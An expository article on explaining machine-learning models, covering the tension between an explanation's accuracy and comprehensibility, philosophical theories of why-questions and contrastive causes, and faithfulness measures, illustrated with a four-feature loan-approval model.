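# Explaining machine-learning models: why-questions, accuracy and comprehensibility

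## What an explanation of a model is, and the two demands on it

A machine-learning model is a computer program that turns an input, such as a loan application or a photograph, into an output, such as a decision or a label. Engineers choose its general form, which has many adjustable numbers called parameters, but they don't write its rules by hand. A training procedure sets the parameters so that the outputs fit many examples. An explanation of the model is an account, meant for a person, of why it gave a particular output or how it behaves in general. The field that studies such accounts is called explainable AI or interpretable machine learning.

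Gilpin, Bau and colleagues (2018) point out in *Explaining Explanations*, a survey of the field, that anyone who has the program for a neural network (a model built from many layers of simple arithmetic) can give a perfectly complete explanation of it by revealing all the parameters and operations. Their example is ResNet, a popular image-classification network with about 50 million parameters, which performs about 10 billion arithmetic operations on a single picture. A person doing one operation a second without sleeping would need more than 300 years to follow one classification. They would end up with the same label as the program, such as "dog", but still might not know whether the network had relied on the dog or on the grass behind it.

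Whether a person can follow a model depends more on its size than on its type. *The Mythos of Model Interpretability* (Lipton, 2016) describes a strict standard under which a model is transparent if a person can work through every calculation from the input and parameters in reasonable time. What counts as reasonable is subjective, but human limits mean it can vary by only a few orders of magnitude. Lipton concludes that no family of models is inherently understandable. A very deep decision tree, or a weighted sum over thousands of features, can be harder to follow than a compact neural network.

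The same problem has arisen in European law. An Austrian mobile operator refused a customer a €10-a-month contract on the basis of an automated credit assessment by Dun & Bradstreet, and the customer asked for the logic behind it. According to *Automated credit assessment* (2025), the Court of Justice's press release on the resulting judgment, merely communicating an algorithm is not a sufficiently concise and intelligible explanation.

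### A model small enough to check by hand

Consider a lender's model with four yes/no features: whether the applicant has a high income, low debt, a stable job, and a record free of past default. The model approves a loan if

(high income and low debt) or (stable job and no past default).

Four yes/no features give 16 possible applicants, which we assume are equally likely. Four satisfy the first pair of conditions and four satisfy the second. One applicant satisfies both pairs and is counted twice, so there are 4 + 4 − 1 = 7 approvals and 9 denials.

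Ana has a high income, high debt, a stable job and a past default. She misses each route by one condition, and the model denies her. Ben has a high income, low debt, a stable job and no default, and is the only one of the 16 applicants who qualifies by both routes.

Full disclosure works for this model because the rule fits on one line and Ana can check her denial against it in a few seconds. This simplicity makes the loan model unlike ResNet, but also useful as an example, because anyone can test a claim about an explanation of it by counting applicants.

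### Kinds of explanation

*Four Principles of Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (Phillips, Hahn and colleagues, 2021), a report from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, calls a model "self-interpretable" if people can read it directly, so that the model is its own explanation. Models that were not built to be understood need a post-hoc explanation, which someone produces after training. With many post-hoc methods, people choose inputs for the model and study its outputs without examining its internal workings.

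A local explanation accounts for one output, such as Ana's denial. A global explanation describes the model's behaviour as a whole. Either kind may use a surrogate, which is a simpler model fitted to imitate the complex one and shown in its place, such as a decision tree that mimics a neural network. Because a surrogate produces its own outputs, a researcher can run both models on the same inputs and count how often they agree.

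Five local methods come up constantly in this literature:

- A saliency map colours each pixel of an image according to how much it contributed to the model's classification.
- LIME, which Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Why Should I Trust You?*, introduced, makes many small variations on an input, records the model's outputs, and fits a simple surrogate (usually a short weighted sum of features) to the model's behaviour in that neighbourhood.
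- SHAP, from Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, gives each feature an importance value for one prediction, using a formula from game theory for dividing a payoff among players.
- An anchor is an if-then rule that holds an output in place while the rest of the input varies: "stable job and no past default" anchors Ben's approval, which survives any change to his income or debt.
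- A counterfactual explanation states a change to the input that would have changed the output: with low debt, Ana would have got the loan.

An explanation that holds near one input may not hold elsewhere. Ribeiro and colleagues warn that features that matter across a model's whole range may not matter near a particular input, and vice versa. In the loan model, raising Ben's debt and changing nothing else leaves him approved, but lowering Ana's debt turns her denial into an approval. A reader who saw only Ben's case might conclude that the lender ignores debt.

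All five methods concern what Gilpin and colleagues call processing, or how a particular input led to a particular output. They compare this to explaining a program's execution trace. Other work explains representation, the information held inside a network, which they compare to explaining a program's data structures. ResNet's billions of operations fall into about 100 layers, and a researcher can ask what a layer, or a single unit within it, responds to. This question may be more tractable for a very large network, but answering it does not by itself explain why Ana has no loan.

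### The two criteria, and the curve between them

Gilpin and colleagues judge an explanation by its comprehensibility and accuracy, which they call "interpretability" and "completeness". An explanation is comprehensible when it is simple enough for a person to understand and uses vocabulary that means something to that person, so comprehensibility depends on the user's cognition, knowledge and biases. An explanation should also describe the system's operation accurately, and it is more complete when it lets someone anticipate the system's behaviour in more situations.

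An explanation can meet one criterion and fail the other. Its audience may understand it even though it is incorrect, so Phillips and colleagues make the two criteria separate principles. They also note that the two interact, because making an explanation understandable can require leaving out detail. A neuroscience professor explaining a finding gives less detail to an undergraduate than to a colleague, and less still to friends with no training. In a weather emergency, the words "Tornado Warning" do not explain why the forecasters issued the alert, but brevity is appropriate because many different people have to understand the alert and act fast.

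The two criteria can conflict because, as Ribeiro and colleagues point out, an explanation often cannot be completely faithful unless it is the complete description of the model. If that description is short, as with the loan model, the reader can be given all of it. If it runs to 50 million parameters, the writer has to leave things out, and the reader will be wrong or uninformed about some of the model's behaviour. Whether the criteria conflict, and how much, therefore depends on the size of the model relative to what a given reader can absorb.

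Gilpin and colleagues therefore propose that researchers evaluate how an explanation method behaves along the whole curve from maximum comprehensibility to maximum accuracy, rather than score it at a single point. They tie this proposal to an ethical rule against simplifications whose limits users cannot understand.

The proposal makes more sense given that many methods let the user adjust how detailed the explanation is. A tree surrogate can be three levels deep or thirty, and LIME can list five features or fifty. Ribeiro and colleagues remark that the limit on features could be as large as the user can handle, but they kept it constant in their experiments and left other values to future work. A test at one setting shows how well the method serves readers willing to consider that many features. A rival method might do worse with ten features and better with forty, which would matter to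 an auditor with time to study the longer list. Some methods tend towards one end of the range. DeepRED, which converts deep networks into decision trees, can produce trees that follow the original network closely, but Gilpin and colleagues note that the trees can be quite large.

Drawing such a curve takes a number for each axis, and the measure of comprehensibility is the weaker of the two. For surrogates, Gilpin and colleagues suggest measuring complexity, for instance by the number of features with non-zero weight, and faithfulness to the original model. But a feature count is only a proxy for what a person understands, which by their own definition varies from person to person. Ribeiro and colleagues similarly note that a machine-learning practitioner may be able to read a small Bayesian network (a diagram of how probabilities depend on one another), while a layperson may be more comfortable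 with a few weighted features. So, strictly, a method has a different curve for each kind of reader.

People can also understand an explanation without having a use for it. In *Interpretable machine learning*, Murdoch, Singh and colleagues (2019) add the requirement of relevancy, which means that an explanation gives a particular audience insight into the problem that audience cares about. In genomics, a patient, a doctor, a biologist and a statistician may each want a different explanation of the same model, but those explanations should still be consistent with one another.

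### One set of words

Researchers use the field's main terms loosely. Lipton found that "interpretability" covered several distinct ideas and had no agreed technical meaning. Ten years later, *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope* (2026) still calls the concept ill-defined. Gilpin and colleagues treat interpretability as a quality of explanations. Doshi-Velez and Kim (2017), in *Towards A Rigorous Science of Interpretable Machine Learning*, define it as the ability to explain or present something to a human in understandable terms. Murdoch and colleagues use "interpretable machine learning" broadly, to mean extracting relevant knowledge from data with models.

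"Completeness" is even more ambiguous. Gilpin and colleagues' definition requires a description to be accurate and to apply to many situations. Some researchers who test explanations on users use the word for breadth alone. Doshi-Velez and Kim use "incompleteness" in a third sense, to mean that the formal statement of a problem leaves out a goal the designers care about but have not managed to express mathematically. The terms below avoid both words.

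| Term | Meaning | Other names |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Accuracy of an explanation | How truly and fully it describes what the model does | Faithfulness, fidelity; "completeness" in Gilpin and colleagues; "descriptive accuracy" in Murdoch and colleagues |
| Soundness | The extent to which each statement in the explanation is true of the model | |
| Coverage | The extent to which the explanation describes all of the model | Sometimes "completeness" |
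| Comprehensibility | How well a given person can understand and use the explanation | "Interpretability" in Gilpin and colleagues; "meaningful" in Phillips and colleagues |
| Plausibility | How convincing the explanation seems to a reader, accurate or not | |
| Simulatability | How well a person can predict the model's output, with or without an explanation | In Lipton, whether a person can work through the whole model |

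The loan model shows why soundness and coverage need separate names. "High income with low debt is enough for approval" is perfectly sound but has poor coverage, because it leaves out the second route. "Only people with high income and low debt get loans" is unsound, since three applicants without that combination get them. "Nobody with a past default gets a loan" is plausible, because people expect this of lenders, but false. An applicant with a default still qualifies through high income and low debt.

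### Simplifying the description and simplifying the model

In most writing on machine learning, "accuracy" refers to predictions, and the usual tradeoff is between good predictions and a simple model. Lundberg and Lee give the standard account, that on large modern datasets the best predictions often come from complex models that even experts struggle to interpret. A developer who chooses a simple model may therefore get more errors, though researchers dispute how often this happens.

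That tradeoff differs from the one between an explanation's accuracy and its comprehensibility. Phillips and colleagues separate decision accuracy, whether the system's judgment is correct, from explanation accuracy, whether the account of that judgment is correct. If Ana would have repaid her loan, the model was wrong to deny it, but "she met neither pair of conditions" is still an exact explanation of the denial. A lender can also give a false reason for a sensible decision.

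*Disciplining Deliberation* (2024) traces the better-known tradeoff to a constraint on the choice of model. If a developer requires the model itself to be simple, fewer models qualify, and the best predictor may not be among them. The paper argues that not every explanation method imposes this constraint. A post-hoc method explains the trained model as it stands, so the model's predictions don't change, but the explanation may be unreliable.

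The two tradeoffs are connected because, as Murdoch and colleagues observe, a developer who picks a complicated model for its predictions usually ends up with one that is harder to describe accurately. Once the model is fixed, though, simplifying the explanation doesn't change the model's decisions. The lender, for example, might find its loan rule too long and want to keep only "high income and low debt". If it puts the shorter rule into the model, three applicants who used to get loans no longer get them. If it only prints the shorter rule in a brochure, all 16 applicants get the same decisions as before, but the brochure is wrong about three of them.

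## What a why-question asks and what would answer it

People who want an explanation of a model usually ask a "why" question. Long before anyone had to explain a neural network, philosophers were arguing about what such questions ask for. AI researchers have borrowed their theories, including some that had already fallen out of favour.

### Explanation as deduction

In *Studies in the Logic of Explanation*, Hempel and Oppenheim (1948) treated an explanation as an argument whose premises are general laws and facts about the circumstances, and whose conclusion describes the event being explained. In their example, someone plunges a mercury thermometer into hot water, and the mercury drops a little and then rises quickly. The glass warms first and expands, giving the mercury more room, so its level falls. Once the heat reaches the mercury, it expands much more than the glass did, and the level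 rises. Anyone who knows the laws of thermal expansion and the facts about this thermometer can deduce both movements.

They set four conditions. The conclusion must follow logically from the premises, and the premises must include at least one general law that the deduction needs. The premises must also be testable by experiment or observation, at least in principle, and they must be true. Someone who had such premises in time could have predicted the event. By this standard, many everyday explanations are incomplete. For example, "The car overturned because a tyre blew out at high speed" states no law and gives too few of the circumstances for anyone to have predicted the accident.

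In the loan model, the lender's rule takes the place of the laws, and Ana's denial follows from the rule and two facts about her. Her high debt rules out the income route and her past default rules out the job route, so the model denies her regardless of her income and job. This explanation is completely accurate. But if we explain ResNet's output the same way, with the parameters as laws and the pixels as circumstances, we get the calculation that takes 300 years to follow. That calculation also meets all four conditions, because none of them requires the argument to be understandable to a person.

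Deductions can also run in directions that explanations don't. Suppose a clerk knows the lender's rule, and knows that Ana has a high income and that the model denied her. The clerk can deduce that her debt is high, because she would have got the loan if her debt were low. This deduction meets all four conditions, but nobody would say that Ana has high debt because the model denied her.

Miller, Howe and Sonenberg (2017) complain in *Explainable AI* that AI researchers still sometimes use the deductive model, which cognitive and social scientists no longer accept as an account of how people explain things.

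### Topic, contrast and relevance

In *The Scientific Image*, the philosopher Bas van Fraassen started from the question instead of the argument. Van Fraassen (1980), in *The Pragmatic Theory of Explanation*, the part of the book that sets out the theory, defines an explanation as an answer to a why-question. Three things identify the question:

- The topic is the fact at issue, such as "this conductor is warped".
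- The contrast-class is a set of alternatives that includes the topic. The asker may wonder why this conductor is warped rather than that one, or why it is warped rather than straight.
- The relevance relation settles what kind of thing counts as a reason. "Why does the blood circulate?" can call for a mechanism (the heart pumps it) or for a function (it brings oxygen to the tissues).

The same words can therefore express several questions. "Why did Adam eat the apple?" can mean why he ate an apple rather than a pear, and the answer is that Eve offered him an apple. It can also mean why he ate it rather than refusing it, in which case the answer has to give his motives. *Explanation's Many Contrasts* adds a third reading, why Adam rather than Satan ate it. *Empiricism and Scientific Methodology*, an earlier chapter of van Fraassen's book, accordingly calls the term "explains" radically context-dependent.

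An answer has the form "P, in contrast to the rest of X, because A", where P is the topic and X is the contrast-class. Anyone who gives such an answer claims that P is true, that the other members of X are false, that A is true, and that A is relevant in the way the question requires. One answer to Ana is "the model denied you, in contrast to approving you, because your debt is high". If the model had approved her and the lender had sent the wrong letter, her question would rest on a false presupposition, and the proper response would be a correction instead of an explanation.

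Van Fraassen is less confident about how to tell a good answer from a poor one, but he offers some tests, including how likely A is to be true and whether A favours the topic over its alternatives. "It was sprayed with defoliant" is relevant to why a plant is alive, but it counts against the plant being alive. "You have a high income" would be just as poor an answer to Ana, even though the model uses income.

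We can also test an answer by asking whether another answer makes it irrelevant. In van Fraassen's example, a university admitted a smaller share of women than of men because women tended to apply to the more selective departments. Each department admitted women and men at about the same rate. Once we know that Janet applied to the history department, her sex does not help further to explain why the university rejected her. Similarly, a feature that is merely correlated with a model's denials may be a poor explanation of any of them.

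Van Fraassen solves the problem of direction by saying that context decides which way an explanation runs. In his story, a tower's long shadow spoils a terrace at teatime. The owner explains the shadow by the tower's height, which he says he chose to honour Marie Antoinette. A housemaid says the owner built the tower that high so that its shadow would cover the terrace where he had once declared his love. If she is right, the shadow explains the tower's height.

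Kitcher and Salmon (1987), in *Van Fraassen on Explanation*, deny that such stories solve the problem, because van Fraassen has no adequate way of limiting the relevance relation. If it can be any relation, someone can take any true sentence, define a relation that links it to the topic, and call the result an answer. A lender could stipulate that the day of the week is relevant and tell Ana that the model denied her because she applied on a Tuesday. But if van Fraassen adds limits, they argue, he must accept that theories can have an objective merit beyond fitting what we observe, which his philosophy of science rejects. Cani (2016), in *The Pragmatics of explanation*, replies that they misunderstand the role of context. *What Are the Pragmatics of Explanation?* (2020) criticises the view that context fixes both the relevant factors and the contrast.

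The objection is weaker for a trained model than for explanation in general, because anyone who can run the model can test a claim about what caused an output. If Ana submits the same application on a Wednesday, the model denies her again. If she submits it with low debt, the model approves her. The person asking still chooses the contrast, but not which features make a difference.

### How a contrast shortens the answer

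The philosopher Alan Garfinkel made the case for contrasts with a story about the bank robber Willie Sutton, which Miller (2018) retells in *Contrastive Explanation*. A journalist supposedly asked Sutton why he robbed banks, and he replied, "That's where the money is." This explains why he robbed banks rather than other places, but not why he robbed at all. An explanation of a model can likewise be entirely true of the model without answering the question that was asked.

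David Lewis held that to explain an event is to give some information about its causal history. That history is vast, so a contrast in the question helps select which part to give. For example, Lewis visited Melbourne in 1979, rather than Oxford, Uppsala or Wellington, because Monash University invited him. The invitation is a good answer because it is part of the history of that visit and presumably would not have been part of the history of a trip to Oxford.

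The philosopher Peter Lipton (not the Lipton who wrote *The Mythos of Model Interpretability*) put this as a "Difference Condition". To explain why P happened rather than Q, one cites a cause of P and points out that nothing corresponding to it occurred in the events that led to Q not happening. Peter Lipton looks for what was missing from the actual history, whereas Lewis compares that history with an imagined one in which Q occurred.

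Germund Hesslow gives the example of a barn that burned down after someone dropped a cigarette in the hay. The fire also needed oxygen, dry hay and a lack of sprinklers, but other barns meet these conditions and don't burn. Those barns would also have burned if someone had dropped a cigarette in them, so the cigarette explains the difference.

Dennis Temple objected that "why P rather than Q?" means the same as "why P and not Q?", so contrasts add nothing. Peter Lipton replied that people can answer the contrastive question while knowing much less than the other question requires. Miller illustrates this with a toy program that classifies arthropods. In its table, bees and flies both have six legs, five eyes and compound eyes, but a bee has a stinger and four wings, while a fly has no stinger and two wings. Someone who knows only that the animal in a picture has four wings can explain why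 the program output "bee" rather than "fly" without knowing everything that made it output "bee".

The contrast thus makes an explanation easier to understand without making it less sound. The answer about wings covers little of the bee classification as a whole, but it mostly leaves out features that bees and flies share, which the asker did not ask about. A writer who shortens an explanation without knowing the contrast cannot use it to decide what to leave out.

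### What Miller brought to AI

In *Explanation in Artificial Intelligence*, Miller (2018) surveyed more than 250 publications on explanation from philosophy, psychology and cognitive science. He argued that AI researchers mostly relied on their own intuitions about what makes a good explanation. He, Howe and Sonenberg had already checked a reading list for a 2017 workshop on explainable AI. Of the 17 on-topic papers, only one based its method on social-science research on explanation, and four evaluated their results with data from behavioural experiments.

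Miller's main finding is that people ask why an event happened instead of some other event, which he calls the foil. They often leave the foil unspoken, and listeners are good at guessing it. For example, "Because she was hot" explains why Elizabeth opened the door rather than leaving it shut, but not why she opened it rather than turning on the air conditioning, since being hot is a reason to do either.

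A computer program may be unable to guess the foil. Peter Lipton showed that a full answer to "why P rather than not-P?" has to give all the causes of P, so that question is a poor default reading of "why P?". Miller suggests that the program could ask the user for the foil or infer it from what would normally have happened. Knowing the foil is useful because it shows which part of the model the user doesn't understand. Studies that Miller cites found that software users often ask "why not?".

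Another finding is that people rarely expect the complete cause of an event. They pick one or two causes out of many, and their choices are biased. Miller and colleagues report that when people imagine how an event could have turned out differently, they tend to undo causes that are recent, abnormal or under someone's control. Someone explaining Ana's denial might therefore mention her debt, which she can pay down, and leave out her default, which she can't undo. Both features affect the model's decision equally, so the choice between them depends on the people involved.

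Miller also found that explaining is social. The explainer passes knowledge to someone else, often in conversation, and chooses what to say based on what that person seems to believe already. Miller therefore distinguishes explanation from causal attribution, which only identifies the causes. A printout of the causal chain inside a model is a causal attribution, and a layperson may be unable to use it. Finally, he found that probabilities matter less than one might expect, because people find a statistical generalisation unsatisfying unless they are also told why it holds.

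The social view introduces a risk to accuracy. Miller notes that the explainer and the listener can have different goals. Users want to know what happened, but a designer who wants them to trust the system may do better with a convincing explanation than with one that is more likely to be true.

Researchers also disagree about whether every why-question has a foil. Van Bouwel and Weber, whose work Miller discusses, think some people ask about a plain fact out of curiosity and want an unbroken chain of causes. They link contrastive questions to surprise. Ana, who expected a loan, fits the contrastive pattern well, but a researcher who wonders how a network recognises dogs may have no alternative in mind.

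### A definition that a computer could apply

Miller uses the structural models of Joseph Halpern and Judea Pearl to make the Difference Condition precise. A structural model consists of variables and equations. Some variables take their values from outside the model, and each of the others has an equation that gives its value in terms of the rest. We can work out what would have happened under different conditions by overriding a variable with a new value and recalculating whatever depends on it. In the loan model, the variables are the four features and the decision, and the equation for the decision is the lender's rule.

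Halpern and Pearl define an actual cause with three tests. A set of facts is an actual cause of an outcome if:

1. the facts and the outcome both hold;
2. changing the variables in the set to some other values would have prevented the outcome, with any other variables we choose to hold fixed keeping their actual values;
3. no smaller part of the set passes the same tests.

Miller calls any part of an actual cause a partial cause. He then defines the cause of "P rather than Q" as a pair: the values that certain variables actually have, and the values that the same variables have in a case where Q occurs. The pair must meet five conditions:

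1. The actual values are a partial cause of P.
2. Q did not happen.
3. In some hypothetical situation that the model allows, the alternative values are a partial cause of Q.
4. No variable has the same value on both sides of the pair. This is the Difference Condition.
5. The set of variables is as large as possible, meaning that adding another variable would break one of the other conditions.

Under the definition, the answer to "why a bee rather than a fly?" includes the stinger and the wings but not the legs and eyes. The definition also covers foils that the program cannot output. If a user asks why the program did not label a spider as an octopus, no situation satisfies the third condition, because the program has no octopus label. The right response is to tell the user this, since no difference between the two animals explains the result.

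A cause is an explanation only for someone who didn't already know it. Miller represents a listener's knowledge as the set of situations the listener still considers possible. The listener must accept that P happened and Q did not. The pair must be a contrastive cause in each of those situations where the values it gives as actual hold, and it must contain nothing unnecessary. Before hearing the explanation, the listener must also be unsure whether it is true. In a more general version, the listener may also be unsure about the model's equations, and the explanation can then include part of them.

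Miller admits that nobody can prove such a definition correct, but he proves that it has properties philosophers have asked for. For instance, switching all the mutually compatible contrastive causes to their alternative values makes the foil true.

### Ana's question and some nearby ones

"Why was Ana denied rather than approved?" has two minimal answers under this definition. One is that her debt is high rather than low, because low debt alone would qualify her through the income route. The other is that she has a past default, because a clean record alone would qualify her through the job route. High debt and the default together are not an actual cause in Halpern and Pearl's sense, because each passes the tests alone and the pair is therefore not minimal. Her income and job are not part of either answer because changing them would not get her the loan.

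Both answers are true but incomplete. If the lender mentions only her debt, Ana won't learn that she would have got the loan with a clean record, even with the same debt. Deducing her denial requires both her debt and her record, because each rules out one way of being approved, but changing either one would reverse the decision. So a complete explanation of why the model denied her is longer than either explanation of why it didn't approve her.

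The useful answer also depends on what Ana already knows. She knows about her debt and her default but not the rule, so the useful part of the answer is that low debt is enough for an applicant with a high income. Miller gives a similar case, in which a user knows the value of every variable but not the checking procedure, and the explanation is part of that procedure. A clerk who knows the rule, Ana's income, her job and the decision needs no explanation, because the clerk can work out the debt and the default from these.

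The question "Why was Ana denied but Ben approved?" compares two decisions that both happened, rather than one decision with an imagined alternative. Miller treats such "but" questions separately. Ana and Ben differ in debt and default. As before, low debt would get Ana approved, but high debt alone would not get Ben denied. To explain the difference in both directions, the lender has to mention both features.

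The answer changes again with other applicants. Suppose that Carla and Dev also applied.

| Applicant | Income | Debt | Job | Past default | Decision | Why Ana and not this applicant? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Ana | High | High | Stable | Yes | Denied | |
| Ben | High | Low | Stable | No | Approved | Debt and default together |
| Carla | High | Low | Not stable | Yes | Approved | Debt |
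| Dev | Low | High | Stable | No | Approved | Default |

Carla also has a default, so only the debt can explain why she got a loan and Ana did not. Dev got a loan with as much debt as Ana but no default, so in that comparison the default is the explanation. Whoever picks the comparison therefore determines which reason is given. A lender that wanted to talk about debt could always compare Ana with Carla without saying anything false.

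Miller's definition also covers questions that compare two versions of a model. If a lender retrains its model and the same application gets a different decision, the explanation has to describe what changed in the model, because the applicant's features are the same in both cases.

### When the questions stop

In *Explaining Explanations*, Gilpin, Bau and colleagues propose that a why-question has been answered when the asker can no longer keep asking why. Suppose the lender's model was a neural network that had learned the loan rule from past decisions. Ana asks why it denied her, and the lender cites her debt, her default and the rule. She asks why the model follows that rule, and the lender points to its weights, or parameters. She asks why the weights have those values, and the lender says the training procedure fitted them to old loan decisions. All these answers are true, but she can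 still ask why loan officers made those decisions.

Miller invents a dialogue that follows a similar path. A user asks why the arthropod program labelled an image as a spider instead of a beetle, and learns that the animal has eight legs. The user then asks how the program knows that and why it associates eight legs with spiders, and the answers refer first to the counting of legs and then to the training examples. Explanations in physics have no natural end either. Hempel and Oppenheim note that one can ask why light obeys the law of refraction, and they explain that law by a more general theory of waves.

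Taken literally, the rule would mean that nobody ever answers a why-question. Miller points out that people give sound explanations without tracing causes all the way back. The causes of any physical event go back to the Big Bang, but most adults can tell a child why a bouncing ball eventually stops.

Van Fraassen's analysis suggests a more workable rule, which is to count a question as settled when the asker has nothing left to learn about its own topic and contrast. Ana's later questions have different topics from her original one. She asked first about a decision, then about the lender's rule, then about the weights and finally about the loan officers. The lender can answer the question about the decision completely without knowing anything about the officers. Miller's requirement that an explanation tell the asker something new makes "nothing left to learn" exact, as with the clerk who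 could already work out everything from the lender's rule.

Even with this repair, it would be a mistake to judge an explanation by whether the asker stops asking questions. People also stop when they are tired or embarrassed, or believe something false. If the lender told Ana, falsely, that nobody with a past default gets a loan, she might ask nothing more, which would be evidence that the explanation was plausible but not that it was accurate.

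### "Why" and "why should"

Gilpin, Bau and colleagues also distinguish "why" questions from "why should" questions. "Why did the model deny Ana?" is about what the model did, while "Why should a lender deny people like Ana?" is about whether doing so is good. Miller makes the same distinction between explanation and justification. A justification gives reasons why a decision is good but need not describe how the system reached it.

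"Why" can mean "how come?" or "what for?", a distinction Miller cites from Daniel Dennett. Planets are round because of physics and chemistry, not for any purpose, while ball bearings are round because their designers wanted them that way. Ana's question about the lender's rule could mean either. The training history answers "how come?", while the people who decided to use the model would have to answer "what for?". To answer "why should?", they would need evidence about who repays loans and an argument that it is fair to treat applicants accordingly.

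A decision can be well justified even when its explanation is disturbing. *Explaining Explanations to Society* (Gilpin, Testart and colleagues, 2019) describes a classifier that predicted breast cancer accurately by learning the resolution of the scanner that had produced each image. If it correctly labelled a scan as cancerous, a doctor could justify the label by pointing to a tumour, but the tumour is not why the classifier chose that label. Anyone who mistook the justification for an explanation would trust the classifier on images from other scanners, where it might fail.

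### Which methods answer which questions

Gilpin, Testart and colleagues think that most methods for explaining neural networks serve the wrong people, namely experts who want to debug a network or check that it is reliable. They call the results "inside" explanations. "Outside" explanations, for people with no technical background, would have to be understandable, be true to the model and answer why-questions. An applicant refused a loan, for example, would want to know why and what would have to change. An extra $1,000 a month in income might have been enough, or the reason might be something the applicant can't control.

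To show the gap, they list what processing methods, representation methods and "explanation-producing" systems can and cannot answer. Explanation-producing systems are networks that generate explanations of their own outputs.

| Class of method | Question it can answer | Questions it cannot answer |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Processing | Why does this particular input lead to this particular output? | Why were these inputs the most important? How could the output be changed? |
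| Representation | What information does the network contain? | Why is that information relevant to the outputs? How did the network learn it? |
| Explanation-producing | Given an output, how can the network explain its behaviour? | What information contributed to the output? How could the network give a different one? |

Explanation-producing systems come closest to explaining why a network produced an output, according to Gilpin, Testart and colleagues, but their explanations may not accurately describe the network's internal workings.

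The row for processing methods is too negative about counterfactual explanations, which also belong to this class and answer exactly the question of how the output could be changed. The examples of processing methods that Gilpin, Testart and colleagues give include saliency maps, decision trees and extracted rules, but not counterfactuals. The row is fairer to saliency maps. Miller imagines a program that correctly labels a picture of a crow. A map that highlights the beak, feathers, wings and feet shows what the program relied on, but it does not explain why the label was not "magpie", because magpies have all of those too.

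Some questions can't be answered by analysing the model alone. Mittelstadt, in *Interpretability and Transparency in Artificial Intelligence*, separates questions about how a system works from questions about how people design, test and govern it. Investigators may also need records of the data and processing behind a decision, and someone has to keep those records while the system is running. After an Uber self-driving car killed a pedestrian, it took several weeks to find the root cause in the car's software. Gilpin, Testart and colleagues add that even a good outside explanation may not establish who is responsible.

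Mittelstadt also objects to calling a surrogate an explanation. In the philosophy of science, an explanation is usually a statement about the causes of something. A surrogate is another model, which Mittelstadt regards as a tool for deriving explanatory statements. If a lender gave Ana a surrogate tree with 40 branches, she would still have to find her own path through it, compare that path with one that ends in approval, and work out which difference answers her question.

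## How accuracy and comprehensibility are measured

If a lender shows Ana a surrogate instead of its model, she will want to know how often the two agree:

agreement = (inputs on which the surrogate and the model give the same output) ÷ (inputs tested)

Researchers usually call this rate fidelity. It compares the surrogate's outputs with the model's, not with the correct answers, so a surrogate that copies every output, including the mistakes, scores 100%.

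The lender's brochure rule, which approves only people with a high income and low debt, agrees with the loan model on 13 of the 16 applicants (81%). A surrogate that denies everyone agrees on 9 (56%), so 81% is less impressive than it sounds. The rate also depends on who applies. If every applicant had a past default, the brochure rule would always agree with the model, because nobody with a default can qualify through the job route. Among applicants with a stable job and no default, it would agree on only one in four.

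Two surrogates can agree with the model equally often but make opposite mistakes. Suppose a points rule approves anyone with at least three of the four good features. It agrees with the model on 14 applicants but wrongly denies two, including Carla, who qualifies with only a high income and low debt. Another surrogate approves anyone who has either a high income or a stable job, and either low debt or no past default. It also agrees on 14 but wrongly approves two. An applicant who trusted the points rule might not apply for a loan the model would have approved, while one who trusted the other rule might count on a loan and not get it.

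### Soundness and coverage

We can tell these mistakes apart by scoring each statement in an explanation separately. The soundness of a statement of the form "applicants with these features get a loan" is the share of applicants with those features whom the model approves. Its coverage is the share of approved applicants who have those features.

| Features said to get a loan | Soundness | Coverage |
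| --- | --- | --- |
| High income and low debt | 4 of 4 | 4 of 7 |
| High income and stable job | 3 of 4 | 3 of 7 |
| Low debt | 5 of 8 | 5 of 7 |
| The full rule | 7 of 7 | 7 of 7 |

Dropping a condition never lowers coverage, because everyone who fits the longer description also fits the shorter one. But it can lower soundness, as it does when "high income and low debt" becomes "low debt".

*Framework for Evaluating Faithfulness of Local Explanations* (2022), by Dasgupta, Frost and Moshkovitz, defines sufficiency, a measure very close to soundness. If "contains a zebra" is the reason given for labelling one picture "savannah", then other pictures with zebras should get that label too. The paper also defines consistency, which compares only inputs that receive the same explanation. *DISCRET* (2024) writes each measure as the probability that another input, drawn from the inputs that measure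 compares, gets the same prediction.

Consistency is measured among the people who are given a reason, and sufficiency among everyone the reason applies to, so a lender can be perfectly consistent while giving a reason that also applies to people it turned down. Suppose the lender gives "high income" as the reason for approving people with high incomes, and gives other reasons to the people it denies. Everyone who is told "high income" gets a loan, so consistency is 100%. But only 5 of the 8 applicants with high incomes get loans, so sufficiency is 63%.

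### Keeping or removing the cited features

Many explanations are just lists of features, such as a few highlighted words in a film review. *ERASER* (2019), a benchmark by DeYoung and colleagues for models that process language, introduced two tests for them. Both use the model's score for the output in question, such as the probability it gives to "positive review":

sufficiency = (score on the full input) − (score with only the cited features kept)

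comprehensiveness = (score on the full input) − (score with the cited features removed)

A good explanation has a low sufficiency score, because the cited features alone support the output, and a high comprehensiveness score, because removing those features changes the output substantially.

We can apply both tests to Ben, who has all four good features. The score is 1 for approval and 0 for denial. We keep only the cited features by holding them fixed and trying every combination of the other two. We remove the cited features by reversing them.

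| Features cited for Ben | Approved with only these kept | Sufficiency | Decision with both reversed | Comprehensiveness |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Income and debt | 4 of 4 | 0 (best) | Approved | 0 (worst) |
| Income and job | 3 of 4 | 0.25 | Denied | 1 (best) |

Income and debt guarantee Ben's approval, but if both were reversed he would still qualify through the job route. If his income and job were reversed, he would no longer qualify by either route, but those two features guarantee approval in only three cases out of four. None of the six possible pairs of features scores perfectly on both tests. A list of three can, such as income, debt and job, so in Ben's case the lender can satisfy both tests only by giving a longer explanation.

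The scores also depend on how we remove features. Suppose we keep Ben's income and job and set the other two features to their bad values, instead of trying every combination of those two. The result has the same feature values as Ana, whom the model denies, so the sufficiency score for income and job rises from 0.25 to 1.

Removing features can also be a problem with text or images. Sun (2026) notes in the doctoral thesis *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* that removal can produce inputs unlike those the model normally receives and can delete useful context. A drop in the score may then be due to the garbled sentence rather than the importance of the missing words.

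### Why the tests conflict

Two minimal sets of features each guarantee Ben's approval: income with debt, and job with default record. Reversing the decision therefore requires changing at least one feature from each set. *On Relating 'Why?' and 'Why Not?' Explanations* (2020) shows that, in general, each minimal set of features whose change can flip the output contains at least one feature from every minimal set that guarantees the output. Conversely, each minimal set that guarantees the output contains at least one feature from every minimal set whose change can flip it.

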